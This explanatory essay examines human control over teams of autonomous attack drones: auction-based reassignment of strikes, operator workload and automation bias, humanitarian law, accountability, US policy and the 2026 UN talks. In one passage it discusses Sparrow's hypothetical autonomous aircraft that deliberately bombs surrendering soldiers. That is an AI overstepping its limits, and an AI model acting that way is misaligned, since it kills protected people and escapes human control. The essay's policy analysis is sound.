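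Several aircraft can also see more of the scene than one. A person behind a wall may be visible to only one aircraft, which can keep watching while another approaches. If the watching aircraft fails, a third can take over. A lone attacking aircraft has to monitor both the target and the street around it by itself.

A team may also be easier to recall than a lone vehicle. If each radio link loses 25% of messages, a lone vehicle that is sent one recall message has a 25% chance of missing it. If three teammates can each forward the message, and the losses are independent, the chance falls to about 2%. Forwarding helps only if the vehicle can still break off its attack.

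Edwards adds that robots do not act from stress or revenge, and that onboard recorders would make it easier to analyse an attack afterwards. In a team, records from the surviving vehicles could show what a destroyed vehicle did. But he accepts that the combined output of several interacting systems may not be predictable.

A team's extra vehicles reduce mistakes if they look at the target independently and keep watching during the attack. If they instead attack more targets based on one vehicle's report, they can spread its mistake further than a lone vehicle could. In Gozaydin's simulations, cooperation reduced the number of real targets killed, so a commander short of weapons or time may be tempted to skip the checks.

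## Can people control a team that reassigns attacks itself?

An attack authorisation is a person's permission to attack a given target or class of targets under stated conditions. If a team can reassign an attack from one vehicle to another, the attack it carries out may differ from the one the person had in mind.

Suppose an operator is watching a missile launcher through a survey drone's camera. The launcher stands in a field, 150 metres east of some houses. At 14:00 the operator authorises vehicle 1 to attack it. Vehicle 1 carries 1 kg of explosive and will arrive at 14:04 from the south, so if it overshoots it will come down in open fields. At 14:03 enemy fire destroys it. The team auctions the attack, and vehicle 2 wins. Vehicle 2 carries 8 kg and will arrive at 14:15 from the east, so an overshoot would take it towards the houses.

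This allocation is correct under the team's rules because vehicle 2 made the best bid. But most of what the operator weighed, apart from the target, has changed. A person walking at 5 km/h covers about 900 metres in the eleven minutes between the two arrival times, so people who were far away at 14:00 could be standing beside the launcher. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of harm grows roughly with the cube root of the charge, so eight times the explosive doubles that distance and quadruples the area.

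### What did the operator approve?

Whether the authorisation still holds depends on the form of control.

| The operator approves | Does it cover vehicle 2? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each attack | No, vehicle 2 needs a new approval | Needs a working radio link and an operator with time to look |
| A target, while the team chooses the vehicle | Yes | The operator may have pictured only vehicle 1 |
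| An area and a class of target for a limited time | Yes, if the time has not run out | Nobody may have looked at the particular target |
| Nothing in advance, but can veto | The attack goes ahead unless the operator objects | Silence can mean consent, distraction or jamming |

DARPA's CODE programme used a version of the first form. According to Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, its aircraft recommended actions to a supervisor, who could approve them, reject them or tell the group to collect more data. Vehicle 2 could send such a proposal as soon as it won the auction, giving the operator up to twelve minutes to decide.

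The second form suits auctions best. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli give the example of an operator who chooses a target and authorises the swarm as a whole to attack it, while the swarm picks which unit attacks, based on distance, payload and similar factors. An operator who approves an attack on the launcher in this way has also approved an attack by vehicle 2, perhaps without realising it. The approval is sound only if an attack by any vehicle in the team would be acceptable.

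Under the third form, the operator sets a boundary and a time limit. When the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a swarm of 103 small drones, planners asked for a flight plan for each drone and had to get used to setting a "box" of airspace instead. Fighter pilots already search boxes for targets that nobody has located yet, but a pilot is there to look at what turns up. PAX's *Increasing Complexity* (2023) points out that an autonomous weapon can apply force without direct human approval for a period after launch. If that period ends at 14:10, vehicle 2 arrives too late, but if it ends at 14:30, vehicle 2 may attack the launcher or a different one that no person has seen.

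An operator with a veto can stop a reassignment only if they learn of it in time. *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) quotes the US Defense Department's definition, which counts weapons of this kind as autonomous even though an operator can override them.

*Target Selection by AWS* (Sari, 2026) quotes official definitions that depend on whether a weapon selects and engages targets without a person. These definitions give less weight to the choice of vehicle, so a team that only decides which vehicle attacks an approved launcher might fall outside them, although its decision affects who could be hurt.

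Armed forces can also combine these forms. Golden Horde's bombs followed preloaded "plays", and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists expects developers to use such playbooks more often to keep some human control.

### How many vehicles can one person supervise?

Approving each attack is realistic only if the operator can keep up. An early rule of thumb estimates how many robots one person can run by dividing the time a robot can work alone by the time it needs from a person. If each robot works alone for five minutes and then needs 30 seconds of attention, one person can run about ten. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) cites tests with simulated search robots in which adding robots beyond about eight brought little further benefit, though this number depends heavily on the task.

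The same reasoning applies to approvals. If one person needs two minutes to review a proposed attack carefully, they can review 30 an hour. If a team loses eight vehicles at once and reassigns their attacks, that person needs 16 minutes to review them all, which is longer than vehicle 2 needs to reach the launcher.

The most detailed evidence on large teams comes from Raytheon's part of OFFSET. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* They collected data on two commanders over twelve shifts in November 2021. Eight shifts were in the mock town at Fort Campbell, and the other four were moved to a hotel conference room because of rain and used only simulated vehicles.

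The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town and the vehicles in it. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, while a microphone and a noise meter recorded speech and surrounding sound. Every five seconds, neural networks trained for an earlier experiment used these readings to estimate mental, physical, hearing and speech workload. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so for visual workload the researchers used an average from a model of a person supervising one drone. They combined the five estimates into a score out of 100 and counted 60 or more as overload. About every ten minutes, the commander also rated the workload from 1 to 7.

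Only 377 of 12,181 usable estimates (3.1%) showed overload, or about half an hour out of 17 hours. The average score was 46.6. The worst shift was a demonstration for visitors. The commander sent out 74 physical vehicles in the first 35 minutes, and 16% of the estimates for that period showed overload.

Communication problems also contributed to the overload. The longest unbroken overload, 4 minutes 15 seconds, came when the radio network kept failing and the commander was struggling to give orders to 30 simulated vehicles. Later in the same shift, drones began falling in high wind, and the commander could not order the others back until the display was receiving data again. In another shift the displayed positions were at least half a minute old, which one commander described as "flying blind". A veto would be of little use when the commander is struggling to send orders or sees only outdated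 positions.

Both commanders said that choosing vehicles by hand raised their workload. One felt "red lined" when he could not trust the automatic allocation. In some shifts the software did not distinguish between real and simulated drones when assigning them, so he had to pick out the simulated ones himself because launching a real one by mistake could have endangered the safety crew. The software's choices were reasonable by its criteria, but those criteria did not account for the people nearby, and neither do the auction's in the launcher case. Yet automatic allocation makes a hundred vehicles manageable. If operators had to choose every replacement attacker by hand, they would take on the same work that overloaded the commanders.

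The study provides little evidence about whether operators can judge attacks. Both commanders had helped to develop the system. Because the "enemies" were printed markers, nobody had to decide whether an object was a launcher or whether civilians were near it. The operator in the launcher case would need live video to do this, but Raytheon's team had found it of little use outdoors in earlier exercises because the images were poor, bandwidth was limited and vehicles often lost contact. Adams and colleagues also measured workload rather than the quality of decisions, and an operator with a light workload can still approve the wrong attack.

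"One operator" also understates how many people were involved. Raytheon's commander received instructions from another team member, while others managed the vehicles and monitored safety. Taranta and colleagues, who built the rival system, divided the human work into five roles. Their "commander" followed the mission without directing the swarm, an operator turned the plan into orders, and a "health engineer" monitored the network and the vehicles. In Raytheon's largest shift, with 140 physical vehicles in the launch area, two commanders each took half of Raytheon's part of the town. An armed team could likewise have one person run the vehicles and another review attacks.

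A supervisor's workload may not fall immediately when a team loses vehicles. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), 34 people watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewers had to name its colour and rate their workload. When a clip had slightly fewer drones than the one before, they tended to rate their workload higher than when the number had not changed. They were less accurate when a clip had at least eight more drones than the one before. The effects were modest, and real software would normally report a missing drone. Still, the results suggest that an operator could remain under strain when a loss leads the team to reassign an attack.

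### When operators stop checking

An operator with plenty of time may still approve an attack without examining it. Psychologists call excessive trust in automated advice "automation bias." In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people monitored instruments in a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable. Those with the aid did worse at the monitoring than those without it. They missed events when the aid failed to alert them, and they followed its advice even when accurate instruments showed it was wrong.

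*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) looks for lessons about autonomous weapons in air defence systems, whose crews have worked with automated advice for decades. In March 2003 a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft near the Kuwaiti border, killing its two crew. A British inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile and that its operators had about a minute to decide. A person approved the attack, so it met the formal requirement of the strictest form of control.

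People do sometimes reject a machine's proposal, as the commanders at Swarm Forge did with the white pickup trucks. But the trucks were outside the area of operations, which made the mistake easier to spot, and the commanders knew they were taking part in a test.

Reviewers find it harder to keep checking carefully after a long run of correct proposals. Suppose a team proposes 100 attacks, five of which are wrong. A reviewer who catches four of the five approves 96 attacks. A second reviewer, whose attention has faded, catches only one wrong attack and approves 99. Their approval rates are similar, but the second reviewer has let through four times as many wrong attacks. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli warn that greater autonomy can worsen this problem, because operators who can leave the vehicles unattended for longer may lose track of the situation and become complacent.

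Operators are especially likely to approve a reassigned attack carelessly. An operator who identified the target as a launcher a few minutes earlier may see the second request as a formality, even though the weapon, the direction of attack and the people nearby may all have changed.

### Limits in advance or a decision each time?

Supporters of setting limits beforehand base their case on how armed forces already work. An artillery crew usually cannot see what it fires at and relies on decisions others made during planning. In the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), Ekelhof argues that the debate focuses too narrowly on the operator and the weapon at the moment of use, and assumes that people did exercise control in earlier operations. *Meaningful Human Command* proposes "advance control directives" to preserve responsibility, with exercises and trials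 to show commanders how a system behaves before they rely on it.

People can set such limits with time, maps and legal advice, while an operator who reviews vehicle 2's attack at 14:10 may have only a blurred picture and half a minute. Limits also keep working when the radio fails. A limit of "no more than 1 kg, from the south, before 14:10" would have stopped vehicle 2 without anyone having to intervene. But limits cover only the changes that someone foresaw. If children had walked up to the launcher at 14:02, vehicle 1 would still have met every condition and attacked.

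In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini propose close human control over both target selection and attack as the default, which states could relax only by international agreement and for specific weapons. They give the person three functions: to act as a fail-safe when the system goes wrong, to be accountable, and to exercise moral agency over the use of force. The launcher case supports their position, because only a fresh look could reveal who had arrived since 14:00. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots, in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) to UN talks on autonomous weapons, adds that meaningful control requires users to understand how a system functions. An operator who doesn't know the bidding formula can't foresee that the team will assign the attack on the launcher to a vehicle with eight times the explosive.

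Having a person decide on every attack is difficult because it requires a radio link, which an enemy can jam, and an operator who has not fallen into the habit of approving attacks automatically. In the Patriot case, a person made the decision, but this did not prevent the error.

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli reject, as a general conclusion, the more pessimistic view that nobody can meaningfully control a large swarm, but they provide much of the evidence for it. They found no general method for relating the rules of individual robots to the behaviour of the group, and no validated way for people to direct swarms as they grow. They also say that a swarm that can reassign its own tasks is more resilient but less predictable. Commanders want a swarm because it can adapt without new orders, so restricting how it adapts makes it less useful, but it becomes harder to say what they have approved as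 they allow more adaptations.

This argument is weaker for a team that auctions a fixed list of approved targets. The operator doesn't have to predict which vehicle will attack, as long as every attack the rules permit would be acceptable. If the vehicles carry two kinds of warhead and can approach from four directions, the operator has eight combinations to consider for each target, whether the team has ten vehicles or a hundred. The timing of an attack is harder to account for, because the scene keeps changing. The argument is much stronger if vehicles can add targets of their own, because the operator then has no fixed list to check.

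Ekelhof and Persi Paoli suggest that commanders may care most about speed and resilience when they try to overwhelm air defences, but more about predictability when they attack soft targets. By the same logic, limits set in advance may be enough when the target is a radar in an empty desert, but if it is a launcher near houses, a person should make a new decision when the attack changes.

### Conditions that stay with the task

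Engineers can attach an authorisation's conditions to the task, so any vehicle that takes it over must meet them. BAE Systems' *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* describes a run-time monitor that checks every proposed action against human authorisation, geographical boundaries and rules of engagement. This is a company's account of a design. A monitor can enforce only what the authorisation specifies, so vehicle 2 passes the check if the record contains only "launcher approved".

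The strictest condition limits the authorisation to one vehicle and one weapon. Vehicle 2 then cannot attack, but no other vehicle can take over if the authorised one is lost, so the team gives up much of the benefit of reallocation. A looser condition might admit any vehicle that carries at most 1 kg and comes from the south. The auction can apply this as an entry rule, much as the manager in Smith's contract net limited bidding to computers in one area. Vehicle 2 would not bid, and a suitable third vehicle could win. However, the operator has more work at the start, because they must decide which differences matter.

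An expiry time on an approval limits how much the scene can change before the attack. It should run from the last time someone looked at the target, because the operator may have approved the attack using an earlier picture. If the nearest people are 250 metres outside the danger area, they could walk into it in three minutes. A three-minute limit would have ruled out even vehicle 1, which needed four minutes, unless the survey drone kept watching and the operator could still call off the attack. Short limits therefore favour fast or nearby vehicles and require more surveillance.

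Expiry also helps when the team wrongly believes it has lost a vehicle. Suppose enemy fire had destroyed only vehicle 1's radio. Vehicle 1 would still attack at 14:04 and vehicle 2 would attack at 14:15, so one approval would produce two attacks. If vehicle 1's permission ends at 14:06 and no other vehicle can receive permission before then, the two permissions never overlap. Vehicle 2 must still check whether the launcher has already been hit. The method makes the team wait after every apparent loss, and it needs the vehicles' clocks to agree even under jamming.

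The system can also request renewed approval after a reallocation, though each request takes radio time and a person's attention. It can limit requests to attacks that fall outside the original conditions. Each request can include a new picture of the target and a list of changes, such as an attack eleven minutes later, from the east, with eight times the explosive, so that the person is less likely to approve by reflex.

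The vehicle needs a default action in case the operator doesn't answer. If it attacks while the link is jammed, the operator has lost control of the attack, but if it turns back, an enemy can protect the target by jamming the link. Circling leaves time for an answer but uses fuel and exposes the vehicle to fire. Near houses, turning back is the safer default for civilians, and commanders have to accept that some targets will escape.

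Logs help only after an attack. A useful log would contain every bid and award, the scoring formula in use, the exact authorisation and the picture the operator saw. Such records can easily have gaps and errors. Adams and colleagues report that in the OFFSET shift with two commanders, the log did not identify who had issued which order, omitted the mission plan's orders, and kept a count of vehicles with tasks that rose but never fell. With a log like that, investigators might be unable to tell whether the operator in the launcher case had approved vehicle 2's attack or only vehicle 1's. Sending copies of the log to other vehicles also takes radio time that the team needs for its bids.

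## Who answers for an attack the team allocated, and under what law?

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, imposes duties on states and people, not machines. Even when the vehicles bid to decide which of them will attack, people have to meet those duties for the whole team.

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. Distinction means that attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives, not at civilians or their property. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage. Attackers must also take precautions, which include doing everything feasible to verify a target, choosing weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm, and cancelling an attack if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. Similar rules in customary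 law bind countries that have not joined the protocol, such as the United States.

"Becomes apparent" is hard to apply to a vehicle team. Suppose a scout drone reports a truck as military, and the attacking drone then records a red cross on its roof. If no person receives that picture, it is unclear whether the truck's protected status has become apparent to anyone. That uncertainty is a poor excuse for a commander, though, because verifying a target surely includes using the team's own cameras. The attacking drone must either break off by itself or send the picture to someone who can stop the attack.

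### One attack or ten?

The protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary" and does not specify where one attack ends and the next begins. Britain and several other countries declared when they joined that they would judge the military advantage of an attack as a whole, not of its isolated parts.

Suppose ten drones use an auction to divide up ten ammunition trucks parked at separate points in a village, and planners expect each strike to kill one civilian. A commander who considers each strike separately may decide that no single truck is worth a life, and refuse all ten. But destroying the whole convoy might stop an assault on a town, and the commander might judge that this outweighs ten deaths.

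Looking only at the total can hide a different mistake. If losing six trucks would already stop the assault, the other four strikes add four expected deaths and almost no advantage. The commander therefore has to consider what each strike adds as well as the total. (This is the marginal contribution that engineers use to reward vehicles, with civilian harm included.)

Several strikes together can do more harm than the sum of what each would do alone. If a hospital has ten power lines, cutting any one may hurt nobody, but cutting all ten may kill patients. A team that scores each strike separately would find no harm in any of the ten.

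Even if the strikes count as one attack, the protocol forbids bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town or village as a single objective. Each drone must still aim at its own truck, and someone must still be able to cancel one strike without cancelling the rest.

The more time and ground an "attack" spans, the less of it a single decision can cover. At UN talks in September 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said that people must control a weapon's effects "in the circumstances of a specific attack", according to a machine-made transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). A person can do this for ten strikes on one village in five minutes. If the same strikes were spread over a day and 50 km of road, nobody would know the circumstances of the last one when the first began.

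### Who adds up the harm?

A drone that calculates a bid may have data only on its own strike, and the operators may not know the total expected deaths either. If five operators each approve two of the ten strikes, each approves two expected deaths, and nobody considers all ten deaths unless someone adds them up. The protocol gives this duty to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". In practice that should be the commander who releases the team, since nobody else has authority over all the strikes.

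Software can keep a running total of expected harm and stop the team at a limit the commander has set. Like a limit of one weapon per target, this fails in a network partition. If the limit is five expected deaths, two groups that count separately could reach ten. Engineers could prevent this by giving each vehicle a fixed share of the limit before launch, but a vehicle could not pass on its unused share while out of contact.

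A limit also cannot replace judgement, because the law sets no acceptable number of deaths. If the enemy convoy unloads its ammunition and turns back, even one expected death may be excessive, though the team is well within its limit.

The same reasoning applies when the vehicle or weapon changes, as when a drone with eight times the explosive took over the attack on the launcher near the houses. No rule requires a new approval for every new vehicle, but a person must have made an assessment that covers the new attack. If the commander had assessed only the small warhead, someone would have to make a new assessment, because the larger warhead changes the expected harm.

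Even a proportionate attack can break the rule on precautions. If a drone with a small warhead could reach the launcher ten minutes later and destroy it just as effectively, the commander may have to wait for it. An auction that awards the attack to whichever vehicle can arrive first would exclude that drone. The designers would need to have the team compare expected civilian harm before it compares arrival times.

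### Can anyone fairly take the blame?

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that using autonomous weapons would be unethical because nobody could fairly be held responsible for what they did. He starts from the principle that a war can be fought justly only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. He imagines an uncrewed aircraft, run by sophisticated artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and might have calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would take too many troops.

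Sparrow considers whether the programmers, the commander or the machine could answer for such an attack. The programmers may have warned the buyers that the system could attack the wrong people, and they cannot predict everything a learning system will do. The commander sent the aircraft out but did not choose the target, and blaming the commander becomes less fair as the machine makes more of the choices. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for others to control fully but are not responsible for what they do.

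Sparrow's argument depends on what "autonomous" means. He accepts that if a weapon is merely hard to predict, its commander can take responsibility for the risk, as with long-range artillery that may miss. He objects to weapons that choose targets for reasons of their own. A team that auctions a fixed list of approved targets is closer to the artillery, because engineers wrote its scoring formula, an officer approved the list, and investigators with a complete log could repeat the calculation. The argument is stronger against a learned policy that finds its own targets, because its designers may be unable to explain a particular choice.

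Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) reject the argument for a different reason. They argue that the crucial moral question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, and that some autonomous weapons could do so. They also think governments have a duty to regulate how companies design and make such weapons. Their reply depends on evidence about the risk, which is hard to collect for a large team.

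Joint allocation increases the number of people who could have caused a mistaken attack. Suppose one company's scout detects a bus and reports it as "launcher, 0.6", meaning it is probably a launcher. A second company's allocation software treats anything above 0.5 as confirmed, because its own scouts use a different scale. A third company's drone then attacks the bus. Each product works as its maker specified, and the error arises only when the armed force combines them.

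Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. In Sparrow's problem nobody controlled the choice, but here several people had some control, and whoever combined the three products without testing them together probably had the most. Responsibility is harder to prove and easier to pass on when there are several makers, but that doesn't make everyone innocent. Having several makers strengthens Sparrow's argument only if competent testing could not have revealed the fault. With 20 vehicles and an astronomical number of possible message losses, competent testing could miss it. Even then, a commander who releases the team knowing that nobody can predict its behavior can answer for that choice.

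### What commanders, states and makers owe

The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes military commanders responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. This covers a commander who ignores an operator's deliberate attack on civilians. The rule does not fit a bad allocation well, because a drone cannot commit a crime for which its commander could be held responsible.

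Prosecutors could charge the commander directly, for example with launching an attack knowing that it would cause clearly excessive civilian harm. But a commander who misunderstood the scoring formula would not have known this. National military law may punish the negligence, though a war crimes conviction seems unlikely.

A state can be responsible for an unlawful attack even if no officer is found guilty. Under Additional Protocol I, a state that is party to a conflict is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and may have to pay compensation. It cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the company that wrote the auction software. When allies combine their vehicles, several states can be responsible for the same unlawful attack, but a claimant may struggle to show what each one contributed. Victims often have no court in which to sue a foreign state. Compensation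 also does not answer Sparrow's question of which person deserves the blame.

The law often protects the developers of a bad formula, even though they are the natural people to blame. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine who drowned in a crashed helicopter, the US Supreme Court shielded military contractors from some claims over design defects. The defence applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the company warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. In the bus example, all three companies might qualify. Governments would narrow the gap by writing duties into their contracts, such as testing the combined team and logging every bid.

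If these replies are right, an honest mistake by competent people will most likely end with a state paying and nobody being punished. The law already accepts this when a well-aimed shell kills a family that nobody knew was there. Treaty supporters worry that autonomous weapons could make such cases routine. Stop Killer Robots told the UN talks that meaningful responsibility and accountability are possible only with meaningful human control. Panama argued that human control is needed to determine who is legally responsible for a violation.

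### The Pentagon's directive

The US military has its own rules in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive did not ban autonomous weapons as of March 2026, when the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) noted that many news reports get this wrong. The requirements below come from the 2023 version.

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It sets no fixed level, so it does not always require a person to approve each attack. Engineers must test the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an adaptive enemy. The weapon must finish its attacks within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operators intended. If it can't, it must stop or request an operator's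 input before continuing. In a team, a replacement drone that would arrive after the time limit might therefore have to turn back or request that input.

Most weapons that select and engage targets on their own also need approval from senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before use. Some are exempt, such as certain supervised systems that defend bases and ships, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected count as semi-autonomous and do not need this approval. To qualify as semi-autonomous, an uncrewed system must not select new targets if it loses contact.

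Reassigning an approved target from one drone to another would probably not trigger the senior review, even if the new drone carried a much bigger warhead. Lawyers still have to review the weapon, and commanders still have to follow the rules on proportionality and precautions.

### What the UN experts agreed

International talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) spent 30 days in formal meetings over three years on "elements of an instrument", a set of points that a future agreement could contain. The group adopted them by consensus on 4 September 2026. (The chair had stopped the clock, and the session really ended in the early hours of the 5th.)

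The elements are not binding. Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder* explains that the group's agreed conclusions could become the basis of a treaty, or of customary law if states follow them because they believe they are legally obliged to.

The definition depends on what a system is capable of doing. In a United Nations transcript, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, records that the group considered and rejected definitions based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. He also explains the difference between a specific group of targets, such as a formation that the attackers have identified themselves, and a class of targets from which the system chooses. A weapon that chooses from a class is within the definition. Applied to a team, and compared with the US directive, this gives roughly the following:

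| What the team's software can do | US directive | UN definition |
|---|---|---|
| Divide six launchers that an operator has picked, and attack nothing else | Semi-autonomous | Probably outside |
| Find and attack any launcher in a valley | Autonomous | Inside |
| Find and attack any launcher, though operators currently approve each attack | Autonomous | Inside |

It is less certain whether the definition covers several linked weapons. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft that the September text replaced, described such a system as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". That wording clearly included a team. The chair's recorded explanations deal with other parts of the definition, so they do not confirm that the September text kept the phrase.

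The phrase matters if a scout identifies the target, a computer on another vehicle selects it and a third vehicle attacks it. None of the three can do the whole job alone, so a lawyer examining each separately might conclude that none is an autonomous weapon. Considering what the linked vehicles can do together avoids that conclusion and fits better with a definition based on capability.

### Control and human judgement

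The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The adopted text refers to "control and human judgement", and delegations argued hard over the word order. Israel said the old phrase could suggest that a person must supervise the weapon continuously. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one kind of control, and that human judgement is the essential part. The new wording makes it easier to count a boundary in a drone's software as control, provided a person has judged that the boundary makes the attack lawful.

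Singapore objected to a proposal that people should be able to act on their judgement throughout an operation, because an air defence system may have only seconds to respond. In the same United Nations transcript, Bangladesh raised the opposite concern, that allowing "indirect" control could make human involvement "merely remote or procedural". An example would be an operator who approved a target hours earlier without knowing how the team would choose the attacker.

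The most important element for reallocation is probably the one on mission parameters. Under the December draft, states should ensure that a system could not significantly modify these without human intervention. In another United Nations transcript, the chair says he preferred "material" for such changes because words like "substantially" were too vague. Türkiye recorded its understanding that the paragraph does not rule out autonomous functions within parameters a person has already authorised. On this reading, a team could freely reassign an attack within its approved limits. But if the approval did not mention warhead size, it would be debatable whether using a bigger warhead changed the parameters.

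The December draft also suggested limiting the number of engagements that a system could carry out autonomously. By September the chair's text had dropped this limit, and the Red Cross, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt were among those asking for it to be restored. Neither the chair's later summary nor campaigners' accounts of the result mention such a limit. For a team, the limit would have to cover all the vehicles together, because ten drones limited to three attacks each could still make 30 attacks.

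In *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch lists other losses, which it blames on Russia, the United States and others. The final text no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Investigators would need traceability to follow a bad award back through a team's bids, and the reply to Sparrow about developers relies on design duties. The chair had also removed a paragraph on making, acquiring and transferring unlawful weapons. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken existing duties.

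The elements still offer some protection. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair told a preparatory meeting that they include measures on responsibility and accountability. They also require that people can understand a system's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. If states take this requirement seriously, it could be hard for a large team to meet, because people can know how each drone works without knowing how the team will divide its attacks.

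### Two more years

The convention's members met in Geneva for their five-yearly Review Conference from 16 November 2026 until early on the 21st. They gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible.

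The members could agree on a mandate to "develop" an instrument only after avoiding the word "negotiate". Some delegations objected to that word, the conference president said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Other reports give the mandate's verb as "elaborate" rather than "develop". The same article, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, says that most countries supported a binding agreement and that the United States and Russia opposed one.

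Russia holds that existing law already applies fully to these weapons. It told the preparatory meeting that it saw no "convincing arguments" for additional restrictions or prohibitions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that attacks cause. It called human control important but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes.

The United States also relies on existing law, but it objects to the term "human control." In March 2026 its delegation proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. The delegation argued that current law does not require a fixed standard of control and that such a standard could unnecessarily restrict legitimate military capabilities. In September it still called the chair's draft a good basis for further talks, provided the draft was changed to state the law accurately.

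The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations at once. Austria had told the preparatory meeting that "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues". It wanted a protocol that distinguished acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones, and warned that separate national interpretations could undermine the law.

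The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and on those that target people, but it does not ask for direct human control of every weapon at every moment. The ICRC (2026) would restrict the rest to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks. A house that soldiers use as a base is a military objective only while they use it, so it may be a civilian home again by the time a drone arrives. For a team that passes targets from one vehicle to another, this restriction would remove many of the cases in which delay is most dangerous. The ICRC said it "regrets" the conference's failure to agree on immediate negotiations.

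Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to regulate the rest (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). It called the outcome a "watered-down mandate". With Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, it had asked for a protocol to be negotiated within one year (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026).

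By September, 70 of the convention's 128 members supported negotiations. But the convention works by consensus, so a few opponents can block a treaty that most members want. The UN General Assembly decides by vote. In October, 163 states in its disarmament committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations. Supporters could move the talks to the Assembly, but Russia has said that would be counterproductive, and a treaty would not bind countries that refused to join.

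## Could opposing robot teams escalate a conflict?

A state can test its own vehicle team, limit what it may do and name a commander who answers for it. But when that team meets a rival's, the outcome also depends on software the state has never seen. Each team would respond to what the other did without exchanging offers, so the two would not be bargaining. Their responses could together lead to a clash that neither government wanted.

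### How an exchange could grow

Paul Scharre, who had earlier led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that the damage a faulty system can do depends on how much it does before a person can step in. Two opposing systems that react to each other may do a great deal in that time, which could escalate a conflict. Yet a side that waits for a person's decision may lose to one that doesn't. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre warns of an "arms race in speed" in which armed forces hand over to machines decisions that they would rather keep.

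Testing can't remove the danger, because rivals don't show each other their algorithms. Engineers can only test their team against a guess at the other side's rules. In an encounter, each side's response becomes the other side's next input, so the exchange can escalate even if no commander orders it and neither team malfunctions.

Scharre was writing about autonomous weapons in general, but task allocation is an obvious way this result could occur. A team may treat an approaching rival as a new task and assign vehicles to it.

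### Two patrols over a reef

Suppose that Blue and Red each keep two drones over a disputed reef, with others nearby. Neither government wants to look weak, so both teams have the same rule: for every drone the rival adds, send two. Nothing happens until Blue sends a third drone to look at a fishing boat. After that, each team takes a minute to notice a change and assign drones in response. The table gives the number of drones assigned to the reef, with Blue's first:

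| Minute | No cap | Both teams capped at six | Only Blue capped at six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 and 2 | 3 and 2 | 3 and 2 |
| 1 | 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 |
| 2 | 7 and 4 | 6 and 4 | 6 and 4 |
| 3 | 7 and 12 | 6 and 6 | 6 and 10 |
| 4 | 23 and 12 | 6 and 6 | 6 and 10 |

Without a cap, the teams have assigned 35 drones after four minutes, even though both followed their rules exactly. An officer who needs five minutes to understand the situation would be too late to prevent this.

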